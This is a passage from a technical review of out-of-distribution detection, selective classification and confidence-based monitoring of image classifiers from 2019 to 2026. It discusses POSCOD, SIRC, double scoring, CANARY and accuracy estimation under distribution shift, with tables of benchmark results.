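and accepts those with the lowest values. (Ties at the threshold may require a random choice, but these are rare with continuous scores.) With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the weight on g is 0.9, and the three inputs in the table score 0.10, 0.49 and 1.81. With α = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.1 and the scores become 0.02, 0.41 and 0.21. The ambiguous input is now the first to reject.

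This version does not depend on how many OOD inputs arrive. If a system must instead answer 80% of all its inputs, and the share of OOD inputs rises from 10% to 30%, only 70% of the inputs are ID. The system must then answer some OOD inputs even if its detector is perfect. A requirement to accept 90% of ID inputs avoids this problem, and the operator can set the threshold using ID data alone. According to the appendix of *SCOD*, the weight on g has an explicit formula in this version, whereas a limit on total coverage requires an optimization that involves clean OOD data.

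The optimal rule in both papers is a weighted sum of 1 − P and g. Its boundary between accepted and rejected inputs is straight, while SIRC's is curved, so SIRC is not optimal in general, even with perfect values of P and g. For example, an input with an MSP of exactly 1 gets the best possible SIRC score no matter how unfamiliar its features are.

However, a weighted sum that includes a feature-based score adds noise to the ranking of ordinary ID inputs, a problem SIRC mostly avoids. The true likelihood ratio changes only when the relative chance that the input is OOD changes. The linear rule is therefore optimal with the true ratio, but not necessarily with a score used in its place.

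Franc and colleagues' results support this. They measured the area under the curve of combined risk against the share of ID inputs accepted, so lower is better. With ImageNet as the ID data and 980 other ImageNet-21K categories (SSB-hard) as the OOD data, MSP scored 17.4. GradNorm, the gradient-based score, scored 23.95 alone and 23.92 when added to MSP with the weight from the formula, because GradNorm's scale was so large that MSP hardly affected the sum. SIRC combined the same two scores and achieved 17.0.

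They also tested the theory with a much better estimate of g, from a model trained on labeled OOD images, which an operator would rarely have. With the weight from the formula, the sum scored 4.5 on Textures, against 10.5 for SIRC with its standard settings. When they tuned both methods on the test data, the scores were 4.2 and 7.5 on Textures and almost equal, at 6.7 and 6.6, on another dataset, NINCO. Much of the sum's advantage therefore comes from having a formula for the weight, and less of it from the straight boundary.

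### What ID data alone cannot teach

The optimal rule is of little use without g, which depends on OOD inputs the designers have not seen. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, had already studied whether any method can learn OOD detection from ID examples alone. They call the problem learnable if a detector's expected risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the number of training examples grows, for every allowed pair of ID and OOD distributions.

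No method can do this if every pair is allowed. Suppose ID measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a system must accept 90% of them. All the OOD inputs fall between 0 and 1 in one application, and between 9 and 10 in another. In each application, the ideal rule rejects the one unit of the range that contains the OOD inputs. But the training data are the same in both, and a system that can reject only one unit in total will accept at least half of the OOD inputs in one of the two applications, however many ID examples it has.

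Franc and colleagues extended the result to joint rejection, proving that without assumptions about the distributions, no method can learn a nearly optimal system from ID data alone. The theorem covers any set of candidate systems that includes at least two different rejection rules. Existing scores may still work on real data, but any score computed only from ID data can succeed only where some assumption about OOD inputs holds, whether or not anyone has stated it.

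Overlap between the distributions causes part of the difficulty, because no detector can both accept and reject inputs of the same kind. Fang and colleagues derive from this the necessary condition that the lowest achievable total risk equals the weighted sum of the lowest in-distribution risk and the lowest out-of-distribution risk, so a single detector must be able to do as well as possible on both kinds of input at once. In a simulation with overlapping data, they trained an energy-based detector on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 examples, and its risk did not approach the optimum.

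Fang and colleagues prove that even without the overlap, the problem is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, both for fully connected networks and for detectors that put a threshold on a network's MSP or energy score. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a finite number of values. But even at 32 by 32 pixels, there are 256³⁰⁷² possible color images, so meeting the condition does not mean that a realistic training set is large enough. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves further impossibility results in a framework that fits the measures researchers usually report.

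Far-OOD inputs are easier to learn to detect. Suppose every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input. A system that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example then never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training examples fill in the ID region. This rule is a threshold on nearest-neighbor distance, and Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbor detector approaches the optimum in this case if the inputs lie in a bounded region. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID ones, so it may be impossible for any method to learn to detect them.

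Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Even under this definition, non-overlapping ID and OOD distributions do not guarantee learnability, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The problem becomes learnable if either the ID or the OOD density also changes smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

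### Estimating the ratio from live inputs

Operators do have some information about OOD inputs, because a working system receives them. Nobody has labeled these inputs, and most may be ID, but they still reveal something about the ratio. Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD, uses them as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on labeled ID data and use 1 − MSP as the estimate of 1 − P.
2. Collect unlabeled inputs from live use, of which an unknown share π are OOD.
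3. Train a second classifier, using the first one's features, to tell the ID training inputs from the live inputs.
4. Convert the second classifier's output into an estimate of g.
5. Add the two estimates with the weight from the formula, and set the threshold so that the required share of ID inputs passes.

The fourth step works because ID inputs become rarer in the live data by a known factor. Suppose there are 10,000 training inputs and 10,000 live ones, and 30% of the live inputs are OOD. A kind of image that makes up 1% of the ID data appears 100 times in the training set. If it never occurs among OOD inputs, it appears about 70 times in the live data. If it appears 130 times instead, the extra 60 must be OOD. They make up 2% of the 3,000 OOD inputs, so g is 2% / 1% = 2. In general, with equally large sets,

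g = (live count / training count − (1 − π)) / π

The second classifier estimates the ratio of counts for each input, since real images rarely repeat.

The system also has to estimate π. Kinds of input that never occur among OOD data have the lowest ratio of live to training counts, 1 − π, which is 0.7 in the example. Franc and colleagues build this minimum into the second classifier. An ordinary sigmoid gives the probability that an input came from the training set as 1 / (1 + exp(v)), where v is a linear function of the features. Their corrected sigmoid is

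1 / (1 + a + exp(v))

and training fits a along with the rest. With equally large sets, a estimates 1 − π. The ordinary sigmoid sets a to zero, which is right only if every live input is OOD. The corrected form is exact if the ID and OOD features are both Gaussian with the same covariance. For π to be identifiable, the OOD distribution must also not contain a hidden share of the ID distribution, a condition that comes from Blanchard, Lee and Scott's work on novelty detection.

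Narasimhan and colleagues propose a similar method that uses an ordinary sigmoid and estimates the ID share separately. They estimate it from the second model's scores on some inputs that are certain to be ID, which directly show how much rarer such inputs are in the live data.

### Results with a learned ratio

The table compares POSCOD with other methods on ImageNet, using the same combined measure with α = 0.5. Half of the inputs in the unlabeled mixture were OOD. ASH, a 2023 score, removes many of the network's feature values before scoring the input.

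| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.4 | 13.5 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| ASH | 19.0 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| SIRC (MSP and GradNorm) | 17.0 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| POSCOD's ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| SIRC (MSP and POSCOD's ratio) | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| POSCOD | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

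The learned ratio did badly alone because it cannot identify misclassified ID inputs, but adding it to MSP gave by far the best result on every dataset. The corrected sigmoid accounts for only a small part of the improvement, since the sum's five scores were 0.7 to 1.4 points higher with an ordinary sigmoid.

However, the comparison strongly favors POSCOD because its mixture contained OOD images from the same dataset as the test, while MSP, ASH and GradNorm used no OOD data. For most datasets, Franc and colleagues trained on half of the OOD images and tested on the other half. The results therefore show what an operator could gain if future OOD inputs were just like past ones.

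Even then, POSCOD did not always score best. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, it scored 8.9, worse than MSP at 6.7 and nearest neighbors at 5.4. The same rule would have scored 3.7 with a ratio learned from clean OOD images, so the poor result came from POSCOD's estimate of the ratio. When the OOD data were handwritten digits, which are easy to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs, POSCOD scored 0.3, compared with 3.0 for the best method using a single score.

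### When OOD inputs are rare or new

Most deployed systems probably receive a far smaller share of OOD inputs than these tests use. In the counting example, when π is 30%, an input with g = 2 has a live-to-training ratio of 1.3, compared with 0.7 for an input that is never OOD. When π is 1%, the ratios are 1.01 and 0.99, and a classifier would need a lot of data to detect such a small difference.

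The appendix of *SCOD* reports results for a mixture that was only 10% OOD. The results for both POSCOD and its competitors appear to come from settings tuned on the test data. POSCOD's score on SSB-hard rose from 5.9 with an even mixture to 17.2, worse than the 16.0 of the best combination of existing scores. It also fell behind on NINCO and OpenImage-O but stayed ahead on iNaturalist and Textures. Franc and colleagues expect the method to fail as the OOD share approaches zero.

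Franc and colleagues' rule allows the share of OOD inputs to change after training, but it doesn't account for a change in the kind of OOD input, because the ratio still describes the OOD inputs in the collected mixture. Narasimhan and colleagues tested the effect of such a change with a CIFAR-100 classifier. The table gives the area under their risk-coverage curve, with accepting an OOD input weighted three times as heavily as accepting a misclassified one. SIRC and the black-box rule both use ViM's residual. The last three columns show Narasimhan and colleagues' mixture-trained rule with different sources of OOD images in the mixture.

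| OOD test data | MSP | SIRC | Black-box rule | Mixture: OpenImages | Mixture: random web images | Mixture: same dataset as test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.289 | 0.221 |
| Places365 | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.199 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.292 | 0.249 | 0.218 |

Training on OpenImages helped a lot with Places365 scenes but made the rule worse than plain MSP on SVHN house numbers. The black-box rule, which used no OOD data, did much better on SVHN. When the mixture came from the test dataset, the rule worked fairly well on all three, even though only 10% of that mixture was OOD, compared with 90% of the other two mixtures.

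The black-box rule also improves less on MSP when OOD inputs are rare. When Narasimhan and colleagues reduced the OOD share of the test data to 1%, MSP scored between 0.063 and 0.065 on all five OOD datasets, and the black-box rule scored between 0.062 and 0.065. This agrees with the theory, in which c_out shrinks with the share of OOD inputs and the optimal rule approaches Chow's.

Covariate shift fits the theory poorly because the rule treats every accepted OOD input as a failure. Narasimhan and colleagues counted all noise-corrupted CIFAR-100 images as OOD, and their mixture-trained rule scored 0.185 against MSP's 0.359, but this measure penalizes a system for accepting a corrupted image even when it classifies the image correctly. A learned ratio could cause the same problem in deployment. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a model trained to tell old inputs from new ones may learn to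 recognize the new scanner, and the system would then reject scans that the classifier would have classified correctly.

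## One score or two for image classifiers, 2025 to 2026

The optimal rule for joint rejection requires the likelihood ratio, but engineers usually substitute a score computed from the classifier's logits or features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores measure something other than that ratio. For example, a network trained only to distinguish cats from dogs may be very confident about an airplane if the airplane has features that separate the two animals. In 2026, two other groups kept the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and added a second score, but the gains were mostly small.

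### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues divide OOD scores into two families. Logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose. Feature-based scores measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's feature space. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from another distribution.

To show the difference, they trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because a network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without the details that distinguish cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks,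 with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

The larger tests used ImageNet classifiers. Much of the OOD data came from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky introduced in *ImageNet-OOD*, whose photographs show things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To find out how much information the features contain, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labeled ID and OOD features, which an operator would not have. Even this detector could not fully separate the two groups, and they call the remaining error irreducible. (That is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might do better than a linear one.)

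They also restricted the Mahalanobis distance to a few feature directions chosen using the OOD data, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist images, so choosing the best directions requires knowing which OOD inputs will arrive.

Logit-based scores failed in two ways. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects from different classes, and a classifier may divide its probability among them. The scores separated these ID photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Images of striped patterns also got about the same confidence as ImageNet photographs. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5%, so it accepted about two-thirds of the OOD images when set to accept 95% of the ID images.

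### Larger models, outliers and combined scores

Li, Lu and colleagues then tested the usual remedies. Larger models helped, but not enough. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP's FPR95 was 77% for a ResNet-50 and 56% for the largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of web images. Some models pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better, but ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already been trained on similar images.

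Outlier Exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on corrupted images and on photographs of the same classes from other sources. Training the network to give low confidence to many unfamiliar images apparently made it worse at classifying known objects under new conditions.

Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

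Adding a normalized Mahalanobis score to MSP helped some models on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features with logits, did not consistently beat MSP or Mahalanobis distance.

Bayesian methods and averages over several networks are meant to measure the uncertainty that comes from having too little training data. This uncertainty shrinks as the ID training set grows, even though OOD inputs still differ from that set as much as before. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes, a Bayesian method became worse at detecting OOD inputs as the researchers added ID data.

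Estimating the density of the ID data has a different weakness. In one of the paper's examples, ID measurements have a mean of 0, OOD measurements have a mean of 2, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The ID density is the same at −2 and 2, but an input at 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Ranking inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC of about 86%, while treating larger values as more likely to be OOD gives 92%. The likelihood ratio produces the second ranking, but choosing that ranking requires knowing that OOD inputs tend to be larger.

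### When a monitor only has to catch errors

One reply is that a monitor may not need to recognize novelty. Dario and colleagues explain that engineers look for OOD inputs because networks tend to perform worse outside their training distribution. If novelty matters only as a sign of likely errors, one can test directly for errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* takes a similar view. Yang and colleagues report that, by this standard, complex OOD detectors do about as well as MSP or worse.

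This reply answers part of the criticism. A low MSP on an ambiguous ImageNet photograph is a false alarm for OOD detection, but it may be a useful warning to someone who wants correct answers. Accepting an unfamiliar input can also be the right decision. Li, Lu and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They counted sentence pairs based on image captions as OOD, but at the usual threshold every logit-based score accepted at least 95% of them. The same three labels apply to these pairs, so BART may have judged many of them correctly.

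The reply does not help with the airplane. A cat-and-dog classifier cannot label it correctly, so a confident answer is a failure whether the goal is to detect novelty or errors.

The two sides largely agree on covariate shift. Li, Lu and colleagues would also prefer a classifier that correctly classifies noisy images or scans from a new hospital over one that only flags them.

### Separate thresholds for familiarity and correctness

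*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one score to judge whether an input is familiar and another to judge whether the answer is right. The system accepts an answer only if both scores reach their thresholds.

In the earlier example with ten inputs, score A ranked one OOD input too high, and score B did the same with two misclassified ones. Together they make no mistakes:

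| Rule | Accepted inputs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A at least .70 | 5 correct, 1 OOD | 77% |
| B at least .80 | 5 correct, 2 misclassified | 71% |
| Both | 5 correct | 83% |

F1 combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, with recall, which here means the share of all ID inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly:

F1 = 2 × correct answers accepted / (all answers accepted + all ID inputs)

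A perfect monitor can reach 100% only if the classifier makes no ID errors. If the classifier gets five of seven ID inputs right, the maximum is 83%.

Li, Sha and colleagues define DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") as the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Their other measure, DS-AURC, is the area under a curve of selective risk against the share of ID inputs accepted. Many pairs of thresholds can accept the same share, so the curve uses the pair with the lowest selective risk at each share. Every accepted OOD input counts as an error.

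Two separate thresholds are not optimal even with perfect scores. They accept an input that barely passes both tests, while the optimal rule adds the two risks together and can reject it. But separate thresholds depend only on how each score ranks the inputs, so they work equally well with a badly scaled score, which can make the plug-in rule perform badly.

### How much a second score adds

The main tests used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for each score alone, and DS-AURC for the same score paired with MSP:

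| Score | Near-OOD, alone | Near-OOD, with MSP | Far-OOD, alone | Far-OOD, with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.6 | 202.4 | 368.1 | 367.6 |
| SIRC (entropy and feature size) | 198.5 | 196.5 | 349.5 | 348.5 |
| Plug-in rule (residual) | 199.3 | 198.8 | 357.4 | 356.9 |
| ReAct | 213.5 | 199.6 | 336.0 | 331.4 |
| Nearest neighbors | 220.8 | 197.3 | 347.1 | 334.7 |
| GRAM | 536.1 | 201.1 | 548.6 | 313.1 |

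On near-OOD data, the best pair of scores lowered the figure from about 202 to 196. SIRC achieved most of that gain as a single score, so a separate threshold added little. On far-OOD data, the best pair lowered it from 368 to 313. GRAM was by far the worst score alone but the best one to pair with MSP on far-OOD data. It ranks the classifier's ordinary errors badly, but that matters much less when MSP has its own threshold.

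The plug-in rule improved on MSP when it used ViM's residual, but scored almost the same as MSP when it used the size of the features. On ImageNet, with the transformer DeiT-B, MSP alone scored 241 on near-OOD data and 98 on far-OOD data. Every version of SIRC and the plug-in rule did slightly worse, scoring at least 244 and 102. Pairing MSP with Mahalanobis distance, with a separate threshold for each, did better, scoring 226 and 77.

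Gains in F1 were smaller. On CIFAR-100, the best pair raised F1 from 67.4% to 67.7% on near-OOD data and from 57.0% to 59.2% on far-OOD data.

### Thresholds chosen before the test

DS-F1 and DS-AURC can never be worse than the corresponding results for either score alone. If one threshold is low enough to accept everything, only the other score determines what is accepted, so the options include every single-score rule. Both measures use whichever option does best on the test labels. Adding a score made of random numbers therefore could not worsen the result, and might improve it slightly by luck. Li, Sha and colleagues also tuned the OOD scores' settings on labeled OOD validation images.

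They therefore ran one test in which they fixed the thresholds beforehand. They chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct using CIFAR-100 validation images, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. They then applied those thresholds to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits from MNIST. The table gives F1, which depends on the mixture of inputs and so is not comparable with the figures above:

| Rule | Thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 | Best thresholds for the test data |
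|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Using both scores raised F1 by 1.6 percentage points over MSP alone, but the pair could have reached an F1 of 31.9% with the right thresholds. The MSP threshold chosen on CIFAR-10 was 0.93, while the best one for the digits was 0.37. Poorly chosen thresholds lowered F1 by much more than the second score raised it. ReAct alone, with the right threshold, would have had a higher F1 than the pair with thresholds an operator could have chosen.

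### Changing the training instead

Li, Sha and colleagues also developed SURE+, a training recipe that mixes and distorts images, looks for flat minima, and averages the network's weights during training. With MSP as the only confidence score, a SURE+ network's result was 173 on near-OOD data and 314 on far-OOD data. The far-OOD result matched that of the ordinary network with its best pair of scores, and the near-OOD result was much better. Part of the improvement came from accuracy rising from 77.3% to 81.7%. Adding nearest-neighbor distance to the SURE+ network lowered the far-OOD result to 253.

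The ImageNet results from Li, Sha and colleagues include exceptions to their claim that SURE+ is consistently the best recipe. For a large transformer, the lowest near-OOD figure with SURE+ was 145, while a network trained with PixMix, an older way of distorting images, reached 140 when they paired MSP with Mahalanobis distance.

The score paired with MSP can also change which network ranks higher. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with CutMix was slightly more accurate than one trained the ordinary way. It also had a better far-OOD figure when MSP was paired with nearest neighbors, 312 against 335. Its figure was worse, 391 against 351, when MSP was paired with KLM, which compares an image's softmax outputs with typical outputs for each class. A joint measure therefore ranks a network together with its scores, and may not show which network is more reliable.

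### Finding what MSP leaves out

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) looked for information in a network's features that could improve MSP's ranking of errors. Their main network, a ViT-B/16 transformer, produces 768 numbers for each image in its last hidden layer, and MSP reduces these to one. For any given image, MSP responds to small changes in these numbers along only one direction and stays almost the same along the 767 directions at right angles to it. The same is true of any single smooth score, so this count shows that there is room for another signal but not that a useful one exists.

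They varied three choices in the design of a feature-based score: which part of the features to use, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with all training images or only with those in its predicted class. When they used the score alone, comparing within the predicted class mattered most, adding 5.6 percentage points to the AUROC. Once they combined the score with MSP, this advantage fell to about 0.2 points.

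Shin and Kim conclude that most feature distances repeat information already in MSP. For example, an image that lies between two dog breeds is unusually far from both, but its MSP is already low because the classifier gives the two breeds similar probabilities. A distance can add information when the classifier gives one breed a high probability but other features of the image are unusual for that breed.

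Their method, CANARY, tries to isolate those other features:

1. Take the features of correctly classified training images, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove these directions. The rest of the feature vector is the residual.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the correctly classified training images of its predicted class.
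3. Convert this distance to s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a greater distance. Convert MSP to s_m, the share that have an MSP no higher than the new image's.
4. Combine the two as w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r, with the weight w chosen on labeled ID validation images.

ViM also uses a residual but measures only its length, regardless of the predicted class. CANARY's nearest-neighbor distance makes no assumption about the distribution of the residuals, which was close to Gaussian in some networks and had much heavier tails in others.

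Suppose an image has an MSP at the 50th percentile for correctly classified images, but its residual is farther out than 99% of theirs. With w = 0.80, CANARY ranks it the same as an image with an ordinary residual (s_r = 0.5) and an MSP at the 19th percentile. With w = 0.95, the equivalent MSP is at the 41st percentile, so the residual has much less influence.

Removing the 512 directions has little effect on the combined AUROC. For a transformer called Swin-B, keeping them changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points, while CANARY's total gain over MSP was 0.8 points. Shin and Kim explain that the removed directions mostly repeat what MSP measures, so including them does no harm. Removing them does reduce the amount of stored data. For ImageNet, the residuals take up about 0.6 gigabytes, and checking an image adds about 50 microseconds.

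### Many small gains

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks under 77 conditions each, for a total of 385 tests. CANARY did at least as well as MSP in 382 tests by excess AURC (AURC minus that of a perfect ranking) and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss to MSP in AUROC was 0.02 percentage points.

The table gives averages over the 77 conditions, with excess AURC multiplied by 1,000. SIRC here combines MSP with ViM's residual.

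| Network | Weight w | Excess AURC, MSP | Excess AURC, SIRC | Excess AURC, CANARY | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 57.8 | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 61.4 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 74.2 | 69.7 | 66.6 | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 87.5 | 83.1 | 78.0 | 83.2% | 84.1% |

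The average AUROC rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, and excess AURC fell by 1% to 11%. The evidence is less varied than the count of 382 suggests, because 375 of the conditions are the same 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, repeated for each network. The other ten use ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, where gains were often larger. The largest gain was on ImageNet-R with EfficientNet-B4, where AUROC rose from 81.3% to 84.1%.

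CANARY helped more when MSP was weaker. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. On ordinary ImageNet images, MSP had an AUROC of 87.8% for the first version and 86.5% for the second. On the altered images, CANARY raised the AUROC by 0.08 points for the first and 0.42 points for the second. An engineer can therefore measure MSP's AUROC on ordinary labeled images to estimate whether CANARY is worth adding.

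CANARY's losses are small partly because of the tuning. Where the residual is of little use, tuning on the validation images sets the weight near 1, and CANARY ranks inputs almost exactly as MSP does. SIRC's constants do not adapt in this way. SIRC matched or improved on MSP in 289 of the 385 conditions, and its largest loss in AUROC was 3.9 points.

Other scores sometimes did better than CANARY. On ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs of everyday objects, CANARY raised Swin-B's AUROC from 79.4% to 80.9%, while relative Mahalanobis distance reached 82.2%. But with ViT-B/16, relative Mahalanobis distance was no better than chance, and its AUROC averaged 50% over the 77 main conditions. An engineer who can test several scores on realistic labeled data may find a better one than CANARY. Without such data, CANARY is a safer choice than the other feature-based scores.

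All these tests used images of known classes, so they do not show whether CANARY would reject an airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class. This happened in Li, Lu and colleagues' experiment, where the network's features for dogs and cats were almost the same.

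## Thresholds and accuracy estimates on live data, 2019 to 2026

Researchers compare confidence scores on labeled test data, but an operator has to apply them to unlabeled inputs. To turn a score into a monitor, the operator needs a threshold, an action for each flagged output, and a way to check that both still work as the inputs change. The right threshold can change a lot when the inputs do, as it did in Li, Sha and colleagues' test on handwritten digits.

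### How many flags are real errors

Suppose a classifier produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong. The monitor flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones:

| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Accepted | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged outputs, or about 8%, are errors. The monitor is good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but right outputs are so common that the tenth it flags far outnumber the errors. For half of the flagged outputs to be errors, the monitor could flag only 0.9% of the right outputs while still catching the same 90 errors.

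Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on what each flag triggers. If it sends a scan to a second doctor, the hospital pays for 12 extra readings per error found, which may well be worth it to cut the error rate among accepted outputs from 1% to 0.11%. Stopping a train 11 times needlessly for every useful stop is probably not worth it.

The figure also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. With an error rate of 10%, the same monitor would flag 900 wrong outputs and 900 right ones, so half of its flags would be correct. If the classifier makes errors more often on the test set than in use, the monitor's flags will therefore look more trustworthy in testing than they will be in use.

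Reviewing the flagged outputs shows how many are errors, but not how many errors the monitor missed. To estimate that number, someone has to label a random sample of the accepted outputs. In the example, labeling 1,000 of them would turn up only about one error, or five or six if the monitor had deteriorated and now caught only half of the errors. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) reports that hospitals monitor radiology AI devices by comparing past outputs with labels that radiologists add by hand, which is laborious.

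The share of outputs that the monitor flags can help estimate the error rate without labels. If the monitor flags 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and the error rate is e, it flags a share 0.9e + 0.1(1 − e) of all outputs. A rise in this share from 10.8% to 18% would suggest that the error rate has gone from 1% to 10%. But the calculation assumes that the 90% and 10% rates have not changed. If a new scanner lowers the scores of all images, the monitor may flag 17% of right outputs, and the share flagged would be about 18% even if the error rate were still 1%.

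### Confidence under growing shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether classifiers' confidence falls along with their accuracy when inputs change. They altered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. Confidence did not fall by as much as accuracy, so the classifiers did not remain calibrated, and an operator could not have judged the drop in accuracy from the scores alone.

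Instead, calibration worsened as the corruption grew, whichever method they used. The table gives the expected calibration error for the median corruption and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the corruptions exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
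| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped with mild corruption but much less with severe corruption, because the validation images used to choose the temperature were clean. On a dataset of online advertisements, it raised the median calibration error from 9.7% to 11.3% after Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the categorical values with random ones. Averaging several networks was the most robust method on most of the datasets, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

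Confidence scores were even less reliable when inputs included new classes. In a test on DNA sequences, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. The 2017 guarantee on selective risk does not apply here either, because it covers only inputs like the held-out ones.

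### Estimating accuracy from average confidence

An average over many inputs may show how far accuracy has fallen even when single scores are unreliable. A calibrated classifier's average MSP equals its accuracy, so an operator could estimate accuracy on a new batch of inputs by averaging the scores. Ovadia and colleagues' results suggest that this estimate is usually too high after a shift.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) estimates accuracy from the change in average confidence instead. Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on validation data, and its average confidence on a new batch is 85%. Using average confidence alone, the estimated accuracy on the new batch is 85%. The difference of confidences (DoC) is 10 points, and subtracting it from the validation accuracy gives an estimate of 80%. This corrects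 for the classifier's overconfidence on the validation data, but not for any overconfidence that the shift adds.

To correct for that too, they corrupted labeled images in various ways and fitted a line relating the fall in confidence to the fall in accuracy. If accuracy typically falls 1.5 points for each point that confidence falls, the estimate in the example becomes 75%.

They tested these estimates with 12 ImageNet networks on six sets of naturally shifted images, including sketches, artworks and video frames. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. The average error was 9.2 points for the simple average, 7.2 for DoC without the fitted line and 5.0 with it.

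Guillory and colleagues also measured how far the network's features had moved from those of the original data. One such measure, the Fréchet distance, matched DoC on new kinds of artificial corruption, where both had an error of 3.9 points. On the natural shifts, however, the feature distances they tried were no better than the simple average. Tests on artificial corruptions alone would not have shown any reason to prefer DoC to the Fréchet distance.

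DoC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 39 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong with high confidence. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced the average error to 29 points, which is still too large to be useful.

### Counting inputs below a threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy by counting. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has two steps:

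1. On labeled validation data, find the threshold t for which the share of inputs scoring below t equals the classifier's error rate.
2. On new data, take the share of inputs scoring below t as the estimated error rate.

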